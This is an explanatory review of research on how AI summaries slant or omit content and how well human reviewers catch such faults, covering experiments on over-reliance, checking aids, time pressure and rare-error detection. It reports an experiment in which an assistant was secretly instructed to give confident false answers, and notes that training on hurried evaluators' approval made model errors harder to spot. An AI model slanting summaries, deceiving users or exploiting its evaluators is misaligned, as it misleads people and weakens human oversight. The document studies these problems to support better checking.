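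The formula counts every change equally, including some that seem fair. One customer praised a tablet, listed its faults and ended by saying they were returning it. The labelling model, GPT-4o-mini, classified this review as neutral but its summary as negative, though the summary mentioned the good points, the faults and the return. The formula counts this as a framing change, but it would hardly mislead a shopper.

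The experiment with readers looked at more serious changes. In it, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or LLM summaries of those reviews, according to the university's own account, UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. They said they would buy the product in 52.3% of cases after reading the original reviews and 83.7% after reading the summaries, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The paper's abstract describes the main result as "32% more likely", but that is the difference in percentage points; the relative increase was 60%.

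The result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the reviews. UC San Diego explains that they picked examples with "extreme framing changes". In their replies to the peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues are more specific: every summary in the experiment had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. (Live Science instead reports that they chose reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, but the researchers' own description is more reliable.) The difference of 31 points is therefore the effect of a badly distorted summary. Among the four older models, only about 4% of all the summaries of Amazon reviews changed in this direction. If the other 96% had no effect on buyers, the average effect would be

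0.04 × 31 ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The real average could even be negative, because it was more common for a positive review to become neutral.

Length may also have contributed to the difference. An early version of the paper describes the 1,000 Amazon reviews as a random sample, but the replies state that they were the longest available within a size limit, averaging about 2,180 tokens, or perhaps 1,600 words. If the experiment used these reviews, participants who saw the originals had much more to read than those who saw summaries, and some may have lost interest in the product as a result. A third group reading short but faithful summaries would show how much of the difference came from the changed tone.

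The participants could not have noticed the change, because each judged a product from either the original or the summary, not both. Extra time would not have helped without the original. Asking the model for a fair summary might not help much either. When Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment, its rate of framing change fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews.

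### What disagreement between models reveals

A reviewer who suspects that a summary is slanted can ask another company's model for a second one. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) show how much models' interpretations can differ. They gave the same AI policy documents to ChatGPT, Claude, xAI's Grok and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. Each model used the same checklist to score how far a document dealt with five themes: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. Because the models scored the documents instead of summarising them, the results are indirect evidence about summaries.

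One document was a US rule, since revoked, on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. With the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audit mechanisms. Grok still treated it mainly as an export control and overlooked its safety and oversight provisions. Across all the documents, Grok gave one theme more than 80% of the total weight in over a third of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify a policy's multiple goals. DeepSeek's and Kimi's results were closer to Grok's, and both models often gave a theme zero.

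This kind of disagreement shows reviewers what to look for, which is the hardest part of finding an omission. Someone who had read only Grok's answer would have no reason to ask about audits. After reading Claude's as well, they could search the rule for "audit" and settle the matter in a minute. Similarly, if one summary of the hospital report mentions longer ambulance journeys and another does not, the reviewer knows which part of the report to check.

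Disagreement between the models does not show which one weights the themes better. The rule's main purpose was to control exports, and a reader could reasonably give that most of the weight. Carvão and colleagues compared the commercial models with their own scoring system, described in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). They developed it from 91 policies and interviews with 24 experts, and they state that no such system can be free of value judgements. One of theirs was to prefer scores spread over several themes to a single category, so a model that concentrates on one theme will look worse by that standard than by some others.

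The cause of a disagreement is also uncertain. Carvão and colleagues suggest that training, product design, hidden instructions from the company and random variation probably all contribute. They found the same pattern in 883 further documents, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern as a whole. To check for random variation on a single document, the reviewer can run each model several times. If the audits appear in two of Grok's five summaries, their absence from any one summary means little. Because an update can change how a model behaves, Carvão and colleagues recommend that government agencies record the model, version and prompt they used.

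### Why agreement does not prove balance

When Carvão and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok what the rule was about, all three described it as a national security document. Only the checklist revealed the differences between them. Models can therefore agree because the question is too vague to show how they differ.

Competing AI summaries can also agree because the tools share a blind spot. Suppose each of three tools has a 30% chance of omitting an objection to the hospital merger. If the omissions are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the objection is in a footnote and none of the tools imports footnotes, they will all miss it every time. Similar training data could have the same effect, as could a prompt that asks every tool for "the main benefits".

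In the browser audit, all three browsers toned down pro-Republican articles more often than anti-Republican ones. This agreement is hard to interpret. It would occur if Xia and colleagues are right about how the articles express praise and criticism, but also if the models share a political lean or if GPT-5.2 mislabelled a few articles. A paired test could help separate these explanations, for instance by using two versions of an article about an invented local politician that differ only in the politician's party.

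When a browser gave a neutral article a slanted summary, the slant usually matched the outlet's. For right-leaning outlets, 9% of neutral articles received a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. For left-leaning outlets, 6% received a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one. The outlet's name may have influenced the browsers, or the articles may have had a faint lean that GPT-5.2 missed. Showing the browsers the same article under two different outlet names would test this.

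Using another model as the judge does not remove the problem. The peer reviewer who criticised Alessa and colleagues compared it to proofreading your own writing, because models with similar training may overlook the same things. Human labels are a partial safeguard, so it matters that the browser audit had few of them.

A reviewer with ten minutes could ask two companies' models to summarise the source, look up the points that appear in only one summary, and use the remaining time to spot-check pages that neither summary mentions. A reviewer without the source cannot do this, because the second model needs it too, but whoever holds the source could produce both summaries and send them together.

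## Two experiments on whether people check an AI against its source

Having the source protects reviewers only if they check the summary against it. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people open an available source and how many of an AI's mistakes they catch with different kinds of help. Both tested answers to specific questions rather than summaries, and in both the researchers planted answers that were simply false.

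### An assistant that turned false in the last round

Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, had 917 people in the US and UK answer questions about YouTube videos. The study had three rounds, on the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the history of the Olympic Games and the 2023 loss of the Titan submersible. Each round had three videos and three questions, and the answer to any given question was in only one of the videos. One question was what percentage of the Louvre's rooms have security cameras (75%). Participants typed each answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Three AI models marked the 8,253 answers by majority vote, and on a sample of 603 their marks agreed almost perfectly with those of human markers.

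The researchers randomly assigned people to short videos (about a minute or less) or long ones (up to about four minutes), and to one of three conditions. The first group had only the videos. The second also had an AI assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the videos and answered questions in a chat window. The third had the same assistant, but in the third and final round it had hidden instructions to give plausible wrong answers, for example by changing a number, date or name, and never to hedge. Participants learned this only after the study. The third group's assistant was right 90% to 97% of the time in the first two rounds and 8% to 10% of the time in the final round.

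The table gives the accuracy of people's own answers about the long videos. Møller and colleagues counted someone as having watched if they played more than half of the part containing the answer.

| Long videos | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Accurate assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Assistant giving false answers | 81% | 17% |

People who had not watched the relevant part mostly passed on what the assistant told them. They did well when the assistant was accurate, but their accuracy fell to about 20% when it was not, for both short and long videos. Among people who had watched the relevant part, accuracy was only 5 points lower than without an assistant for long videos and 9 points lower for short ones. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

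People skipped the relevant part of a video more often when the video was long. Without an assistant, they skipped it for 21% of the questions about short videos and 28% of those about long ones. In the round with false answers, they skipped it for about 45% and 60%. People had fifteen minutes for a round, and its three long videos lasted less than ten minutes in total, so a shortage of time does not explain the difference. The participants were paid and had nothing at stake in the answers, so they had little reason to watch a video when the assistant could reply at once.

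Their reliance also grew with experience. Among people with long videos and an assistant that stayed accurate, the share of answers based on the assistant alone rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third. This was reasonable, since their assistant had been right about 89% of the time on average over the first two rounds, compared with 86% for people who watched the long videos without help. But relying on the assistant would not protect them if it became less accurate in the third round, because its answers would sound just as sure as before.

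A minority of people did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 16% of the questions in the false round, compared with 8% when the assistant was accurate. With long videos, the figures were 14% and 10%. For another 5% of the long-video questions in the false round, people opened a video after asking the assistant but missed the part that would have exposed the mistake.

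### People chose whether to watch

The gap between 81% and 17% does not measure the effect of watching, because Møller and colleagues did not randomly assign who watched. People who chose to watch may also have been more careful or more sceptical. In the false round, some people probably watched the video because they already doubted the assistant's answer.

The no-assistant group shows how much else differs between the two columns. Its members who had not watched the relevant part still got half of the answers right. Some presumably knew the answer already, and others may have seen just under half of the relevant part. Møller and colleagues also could not rule out that some people used another AI system.

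Even the small drop of 5 points among those who watched is uncertain. Without an assistant, about 72% of the answers about long videos came from people who had watched the relevant part, compared with about 40% in the false round. If the people who kept watching were the most careful, the drop understates how far a false answer would mislead an average person who had seen the video.

The comparison between whole conditions avoids this problem, because chance decided who got which assistant. Combining the accuracy figures with the shares who watched gives a rough estimate for long videos:

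no assistant: 0.72 × 86% + 0.28 × 50% ≈ 76%

false answers: 0.40 × 81% + 0.60 × 17% ≈ 43%

An assistant that started giving false information after two good rounds therefore caused people to get about a third of all their answers wrong, whatever their reasons for watching or not watching. To measure the effect of watching itself, an experiment would have to require a randomly chosen half of the participants to watch.

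### Three ways to check an answer

Participants in Møller and colleagues' experiment could ignore the source altogether. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, studied people who did look at something before deciding, and varied what they saw.

The researchers recruited 162 members of the US public to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five entries: the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The AI's own entries were all correct, so the researchers had the model write plausible false versions and mixed these in until 30% of the entries were wrong. For example, one article reports that putting out food for predators cut raids on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. In the false version,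 predator sightings fell by 70%.

Participants knew that their task was to mark each entry as correct or incorrect. They did so in three groups of 54, each with a different aid:

- The full article, which they could scroll through and search.
- Three paragraphs from the article, chosen by a standard search formula called BM25. It ranks paragraphs by the words they share with a query, and gives rare words more weight. The query here was the name of the entry plus the AI's answer.
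- An explanation by an AI that had received the article and the answer, with instructions to justify the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Entries judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong entries detected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
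| Correct entries rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Irons and colleagues plot the detection rates in a chart without printing the numbers, but the rates follow from two other rows. Let A be the share of entries that people judged correctly, C the share they accepted, and d the share of wrong entries they detected. Correct entries that people accepted count towards both A and C, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Only the wrong entries, 30% of the total, remain:

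A − C = 0.3d − 0.3(1 − d), so d = ½ + (A − C)/0.6.

For the explanations, this gives a detection rate of ½ + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6 ≈ 0.41. People with an AI explanation missed about six in ten of the wrong entries, compared with about two in ten for people with the passages. The explanation group's detection rate was significantly lower than either other group's.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because the three groups differed by less than five points, which chance could explain. People with explanations accepted nearly every entry, but most entries were correct, so someone who approved them all unread would have scored 70%.

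The problem gets worse when errors are rare, as they probably are in a tool an organisation has chosen to use. If only 5% of the entries were wrong and people behaved as they did here, the explanation group would judge 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 41% ≈ 95% of entries correctly, compared with 90% for the full article and 84% for the passages. A manager who compared the aids by overall accuracy would choose the explanations, even though people using them caught the fewest errors.

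The detection rates also describe unusually diligent users. Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's data for an article if the participant had not opened the aid for it or, with passages and explanations, had opened the aid for fewer than four of the five entries. So the 74% detection rate with the full article applies only to people who opened it. Reviewers who often skip the source, as most people given long videos did, would catch fewer errors.

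### Why explanations hurt and passages did not

Readers who are shown a passage from the article can judge the evidence themselves. Someone checking the claim about predator sightings would probably see the paragraph about nest raids, find the figures 53% and 22%, and notice that neither matches the claim. An explanation includes a verdict and uses the AI's words instead of the article's, so the reader may see only a fluent argument for the wrong number.

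Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, which found that automating information gathering usually helps people, but automating the decision makes them disengage and become worse at catching mistakes. Trust ratings in the experiment fit this account. The group given explanations did not trust them more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But they rated their trust in the AI that produced the *answers* at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the passage group. People who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers, though accepting the answers may have led them to trust it.

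The design may have made explanations look worse than they need to be. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had told the model to justify whatever answer it received. The model sometimes explained why a false answer was wrong anyway, and some of the 41% may come from those cases. The result therefore applies to explanations written in support of an answer, which is what a tool produces when it explains its own output. An AI that argued both for and against the answer might do less harm, though Irons and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces *over-reliance* (accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or incomplete) without eliminating it.

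A larger experiment produced the same contrast. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people an AI's answers to difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. When the AI gave only a wrong answer, 78% of people's responses agreed with it. Agreement rose to 83% when the AI added supporting details, and fell to 68% when it instead added links to real and mostly relevant sources. With both, agreement was 77%, so the details cancelled most of the benefit of the links.

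Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, even people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between people who watched the videos and people who did not.

Passages may not work better than the full article when people check summaries. The entries in the CSIRO experiment included simple facts, such as a location, and longer answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats. On the longer answers, which are closer to a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not cover a list of threats that the article mentions in five places. People with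 passages tended to reject longer answers, perhaps because they could not find support for every part. That tendency would explain why they rejected so many correct entries.

### Confidence as a warning sign

Reviewers may feel sure of their judgement without good reason. People are *calibrated* if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 70% of the time when they feel 70% sure. People in these experiments were far from calibrated. In Møller and colleagues' false round, those who had not watched the relevant part were wrong about four times in five, but were only slightly less confident than those who had. In the CSIRO experiment, people with passages caught twice as many errors as people with explanations, but both groups rated their confidence at 4.2.

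In Kim and colleagues' results, people were more confident when an answer came with more material, whether or not the material helped them. For wrong answers, supporting details raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7 but lowered their accuracy from 22% to 17%. Links to sources raised confidence nearly as much, to 5.4, and raised accuracy to 32%.

Part of the reason may be that having an answer available makes it harder to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. It does not establish whether people trust the AI, find it easier to commit once they see an answer, or mistake fluent writing for knowledge. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, so the effect might differ for a tool that is usually right. But a useful AI can also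 make people overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI assistance but overestimated their own score by about 4 points.

Professional knowledge does not reliably fix this. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained an error or a harmful omission. These were drafts rather than summaries. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

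These are mostly group averages, so a particular reviewer's doubts about a particular summary may still be worth following up, but a lack of doubt carries little information. To find out which summaries need a second look, an organisation would learn more by recording whether the reviewer opened the source than by asking how sure they felt.

Covert slant could make confidence an even worse guide. Someone who looks up a false claim may discover the error, but someone who looks up the eight findings in the hospital summary will find all of them in the report and will probably trust the summary more afterwards.

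### From false answers to missing facts

In both experiments the source contradicted the planted answers, and the participants knew what to look for. Someone asked about security cameras could go to the part of the video about them. But if a summary of the hospital report leaves out ambulance journeys, nothing prompts the reviewer to check that part of the report.

The three aids in the CSIRO experiment would handle that summary differently. Suppose the summary includes the claim that the merger would save £2 million a year. A search formula that looks for paragraphs sharing words with this claim will find the ones about savings. If one of them adds that the saving depends on the building work finishing on time, the reviewer will see the condition that the summary dropped. But the paragraph on longer ambulance journeys contains neither "save" nor "million", so it will rank low for this claim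 and for the seven others. Retrieving passages that match a summary's claims can reveal a dropped condition nearby, but it cannot show the reviewer a separate finding that the summary omitted entirely.

An AI explanation could truthfully confirm all eight findings and still not reveal that objections are missing. The full report contains those objections, but a reviewer who searches it for "£2 million" will find the savings and miss them.

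The detection rates of 74% and 81% may therefore overstate how well people would catch omissions, and the rate for passages may overstate it most. The small loss of accuracy among people who watched the relevant part of a video may also understate the loss from a slanted summary, because the reviewer would have no reason to look for the relevant part. These are inferences, since neither experiment planted an omission.

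The most direct evidence on omissions supports the inference. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries with short medical sources, either conversations with patients or hospital records, and to highlight important content missing from the summary. The clinicians knew what kind of fault to look for, had the source in front of them and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. Without further help, they found 50.4% of the omissions. Some of the misses may be differences of opinion, since an AI model had decided what counted as an important omission and even clinicians do not always agree on that. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only three readers and 38 unaided reviews. Still, these clinicians missed about half the omissions under better conditions than most reviewers have.

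*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Biro and colleagues, apparently the one with the drafted replies, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Four flawed drafts are too few to establish that omissions are generally as easy to catch. Physicians also know what a safe reply to a patient should contain, so they can notice a missing warning without looking anything up, while someone reading about an unfamiliar merger doesn't know what the summary should include. Where reviewers do know, the inference is weaker, and they may catch omissions as often as false statements, though that would not be very often, since the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts.

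AI checkers do catch additions and alterations more reliably than omissions. Fox and colleagues built pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with a single fault, and had AI models score both against the transcript of the consultation. Eight checker designs gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something had been left out (50% is chance). So if a reviewer asks a second AI whether a summary has left anything out, a reply of "no" is weak evidence that the summary is complete.

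Slanted summaries can also change minds when other search results are on the same page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had no summary. Compared with people who saw no summary, readers' attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the side the summary stressed. The effect was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Xu and colleagues did not test whether readers noticed the slant.

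### Aids that start from the source

Each aid in the CSIRO experiment started from the AI's answer, but finding omissions requires starting from the source. Fox and colleagues found that starting from the source helps AI checkers too. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, it caught 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions, depending on the version, and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of the intact ones. It still missed most of the notes with omissions, but its flags were now worth following up.

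Bedi and colleagues gave their clinicians an aid of this kind. It highlights source sentences that seem important and that the summary does not appear to cover. With it, the share of omissions that either the clinicians found or the tool highlighted rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The share that the clinicians found themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. They also found omissions that the tool had not flagged, so they did not simply defer to it.

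The same approach could help a reviewer of the hospital report. A tool could show the three important paragraphs that match nothing in the summary, one of which might well be about ambulances, instead of three that match the claim about savings. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the CSIRO experiment with true but one-sided entries and comparing the two kinds of passages.

The saving in effort shrinks as documents get longer. Bedi and colleagues set their tool to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average. For conversations with patients, the tool had to highlight 29% of the source sentences for reviewers to read. For hospital records, which are longer and lose more in the summary, it had to highlight 62%.

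## What time pressure and workload do to checking

The clinicians who found only half of the omissions in medical summaries spent more than eleven minutes on each review. Many reviewers have far less time, and "time pressure" can refer to several problems. Reviewers may have too few minutes for each summary, or other work may compete for their attention. They may also stop expecting a bad summary after reading a hundred sound ones, however much time they have. Extra time solves the first problem, but it may do little for reviewers who are distracted or no longer expect to find a fault.

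### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested time pressure directly in *Stuck on Suggestions*, though with images instead of summaries. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false result if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working detection program, very accurate on about half of the images but substantially wrong on the rest.

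Researchers often measure how far advice moves people with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

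|final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|).

This also gives 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5 in the example. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but small. For a pathologist who starts 20 points from the AI, an extra 0.06 means moving 1.2 points further towards it, while the typical error was about 12 points. With so few participants, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.11.

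A weakness in the measure could explain part of the rise. If the pathologist's second estimate is 10%, they have moved away from the AI, and the original formula gives −0.5. The adapted version gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, which looks like mild reliance. People who judge an image twice, two weeks apart, will rarely give exactly the same figure, so some of the 0.48 would probably appear even if nobody looked at the AI's estimate. Hurried estimates are likely to vary more, which would push the score up further. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, so it can't show how much of the score comes from this variation.

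Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts a pathologist's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The model accounts for the direction in which estimates moved, but it doesn't fully isolate the AI's influence. The AI's figure carries information about the image, so it would help predict a pathologist's second estimate even if the pathologist had never seen that figure.

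The countdown did not make people accept wrong advice more often. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which someone started on the correct side of a 25% threshold used for DNA sequencing, then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases, chance could easily produce that gap.

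Relying on AI a little more under pressure may have been sensible. Without AI, the average error was 13.6 points when people had time and 15.3 when they were hurried. With AI, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2, so hurried people with AI did slightly better than unhurried people without it.

Unlike a reviewer checking a summary, these pathologists had the whole source in front of them and could take it in at a glance. Ten seconds is enough to make a rough estimate from an image, but not to compare a summary with a 40-page report. Real pressure also tends to come from a pile of cases, as it does for asylum caseworkers, rather than from a time limit on each one. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that time pressure shifts people's judgement towards an AI's, but it gives little idea of how large the shift would be for summaries.

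### Ten minutes or thirty

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the reviewer's task. The researchers asked 393 people in the US to imagine that they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the water and was offering to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

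Half the participants had 10 minutes to write an essay, which pilot studies had shown was too little, and half had 30, which was plenty. Within each half, some could use a chatbot with access to all seven documents only during the first third of the time, some only during the last third, some throughout, and some never. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and assessment of a document's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could from memory.

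| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Documents recalled, 10 min | Documents recalled, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who got it at the end. They also scored higher than people who never had it, but that difference could be due to chance. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The abstract's claim that early access "impaired" performance when time was sufficient is firmer than the results allow, because none of the differences in essay scores at 30 minutes is significant by itself. There is much stronger evidence that the benefit of extra time depended on when people had the chatbot. Twenty more minutes added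 3.0 points for people who never had it and 3.9 for those who got it at the end, but only 1.2 for those who had it throughout and 0.7 for those who had it only at the start.

People who started with the AI made less use of the additional time and returned to the documents less. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without it. They also recalled about one fewer document and were worse at judging which documents were trustworthy (34% correct compared with 44%). When Zhi and colleagues asked people with 10 minutes and early access to the chatbot how they had worked, 36% said they had it summarise the documents, which was the most common answer.

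Allowing more time may not fix poor checking, because a reviewer who reads the summary first may treat the job as mostly done and leave the extra minutes unused. The experiment can't show how many slanted summaries such a reviewer would miss, since Zhi and colleagues planted no slant and found no misrepresentations when they tested the chatbot. But it suggests that a reviewer with enough time should start with the source.

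When people had 30 minutes, the chatbot was still useful even if they got it late. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer. It averaged 4.4 for people who never had the chatbot and 3.4 for people who got it late, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people in the late-access group had written only arguments against the offer, then added about two in favour that the chatbot had also mentioned. When people had 10 minutes, late access helped little, and 38% of those who had it barely used the chatbot.

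### Twenty minutes for four papers

People who know they should check may still not do it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches them with claims in the source papers. It flags claims that the papers do not support and, unusually, lists claims in the papers that the answer omits. In a test, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with this interface and one with an interface that had ordinary links to source passages.

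PaperTrail lowered participants' average trust in the AI from 4.2 to 3.7 out of 7, but they didn't edit more. On a scale where 1 means leaving the AI's draft untouched, the average was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail.

More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per draft, but the four source papers were 11 to 16 pages each, and reading them all would have taken at least an hour and a half. "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint," one participant wrote. Another did not believe everything in the AI's output was accurate but considered it "close enough to complete the task at hand".

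These accounts are plausible, but people can be wrong about why they did something, and nobody in this study had a longer session for comparison. The system was also slow, the interface was cluttered, and the participants were unpaid volunteers editing text about somebody else's research, any of which could have discouraged editing. The number of edits is also an imperfect measure, since a participant who checked a draft and found it sound had no reason to change it. Even so, the study suggests that a tool that lists missing claims helps only if reviewers have time to decide which of them matter.

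Time pressure can also make checking harder before anyone requests a summary, because training a model on approval from hurried evaluators has made its errors harder for them to spot.

### Attention divided among tasks

A reviewer with enough time can still miss a fault because something else needs attention. The classic evidence comes from aviation research. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

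For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those with the variable system. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, participants caught them very efficiently, however reliable the system was. People therefore missed malfunctions when they had other things to do and the system's steady performance gave them little reason to look. The malfunctions were not too hard to see, and boredom with a reliable system was not enough to make people miss them.

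This lapse in monitoring is usually called *automation complacency*. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to make mistakes by following an automated aid. If this holds for summaries, a policy that only tells staff to check each one is a weak safeguard.

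The simulator experiment suggests changing the working conditions instead. A social worker who approves summaries between phone calls might catch more if they set aside half an hour to do nothing but review them. The total time spent reviewing would stay the same. This may not work as well as it did in the simulator, because a pilot can see a malfunction on the instruments, while a reviewer can't see from the summary alone that an objection is missing.

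### When faults are rare

People can miss faults because the faults are rare, even when they have time and no distractions. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that newly trained screeners also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar findings for radiologists and for drivers watching for hazards.

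People miss rare targets mostly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to answer "present", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change.

In a simple model, a reviewer's doubt about a summary averages 0 for sound summaries and 2 for slanted ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A reviewer who opens the source whenever the doubt exceeds 1 will miss 16% of the slanted summaries and needlessly investigate 16% of the sound ones. If the reviewer raises the threshold to 2, the misses rise to 50% and the needless investigations fall to 2%, even though the reviewer is just as able to tell slanted summaries from sound ones.

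Raising the threshold for investigating a summary can be reasonable. Among 1,000 summaries of which ten are slanted, the higher threshold misses about three more slanted ones but avoids about 135 needless investigations, which would take about 45 hours at 20 minutes each. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how much harm the three additional missed summaries could do.

Extra time may not help much with this problem. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with short time limits, longer limits and none, although those experiments also differed in other ways. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which researchers tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was a burst of trials in which targets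 were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right, and it also raised false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay did help.

An organisation could copy that remedy by deleting most of the objections from some balanced summaries, mixing those summaries into a practice batch and telling reviewers afterwards which ones it had altered. False alarms would take up reviewers' time, but opening a source unnecessarily does less harm than ordering an unnecessary biopsy.

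These results come from visual search, which differs from reading. The effect may also be weaker at work than in the laboratory, because Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people received feedback after every answer, and reviewers seldom learn whether a summary they approved was slanted. There were also signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published. Still, the rarity of errors is a reason to doubt that detection rates from experiments apply in offices. In the CSIRO experiment on checking an AI's answers, 30% of the entries were wrong, and people would probably catch a smaller share of the errors if only 1% were wrong.

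### Sixty minutes for thirty summaries

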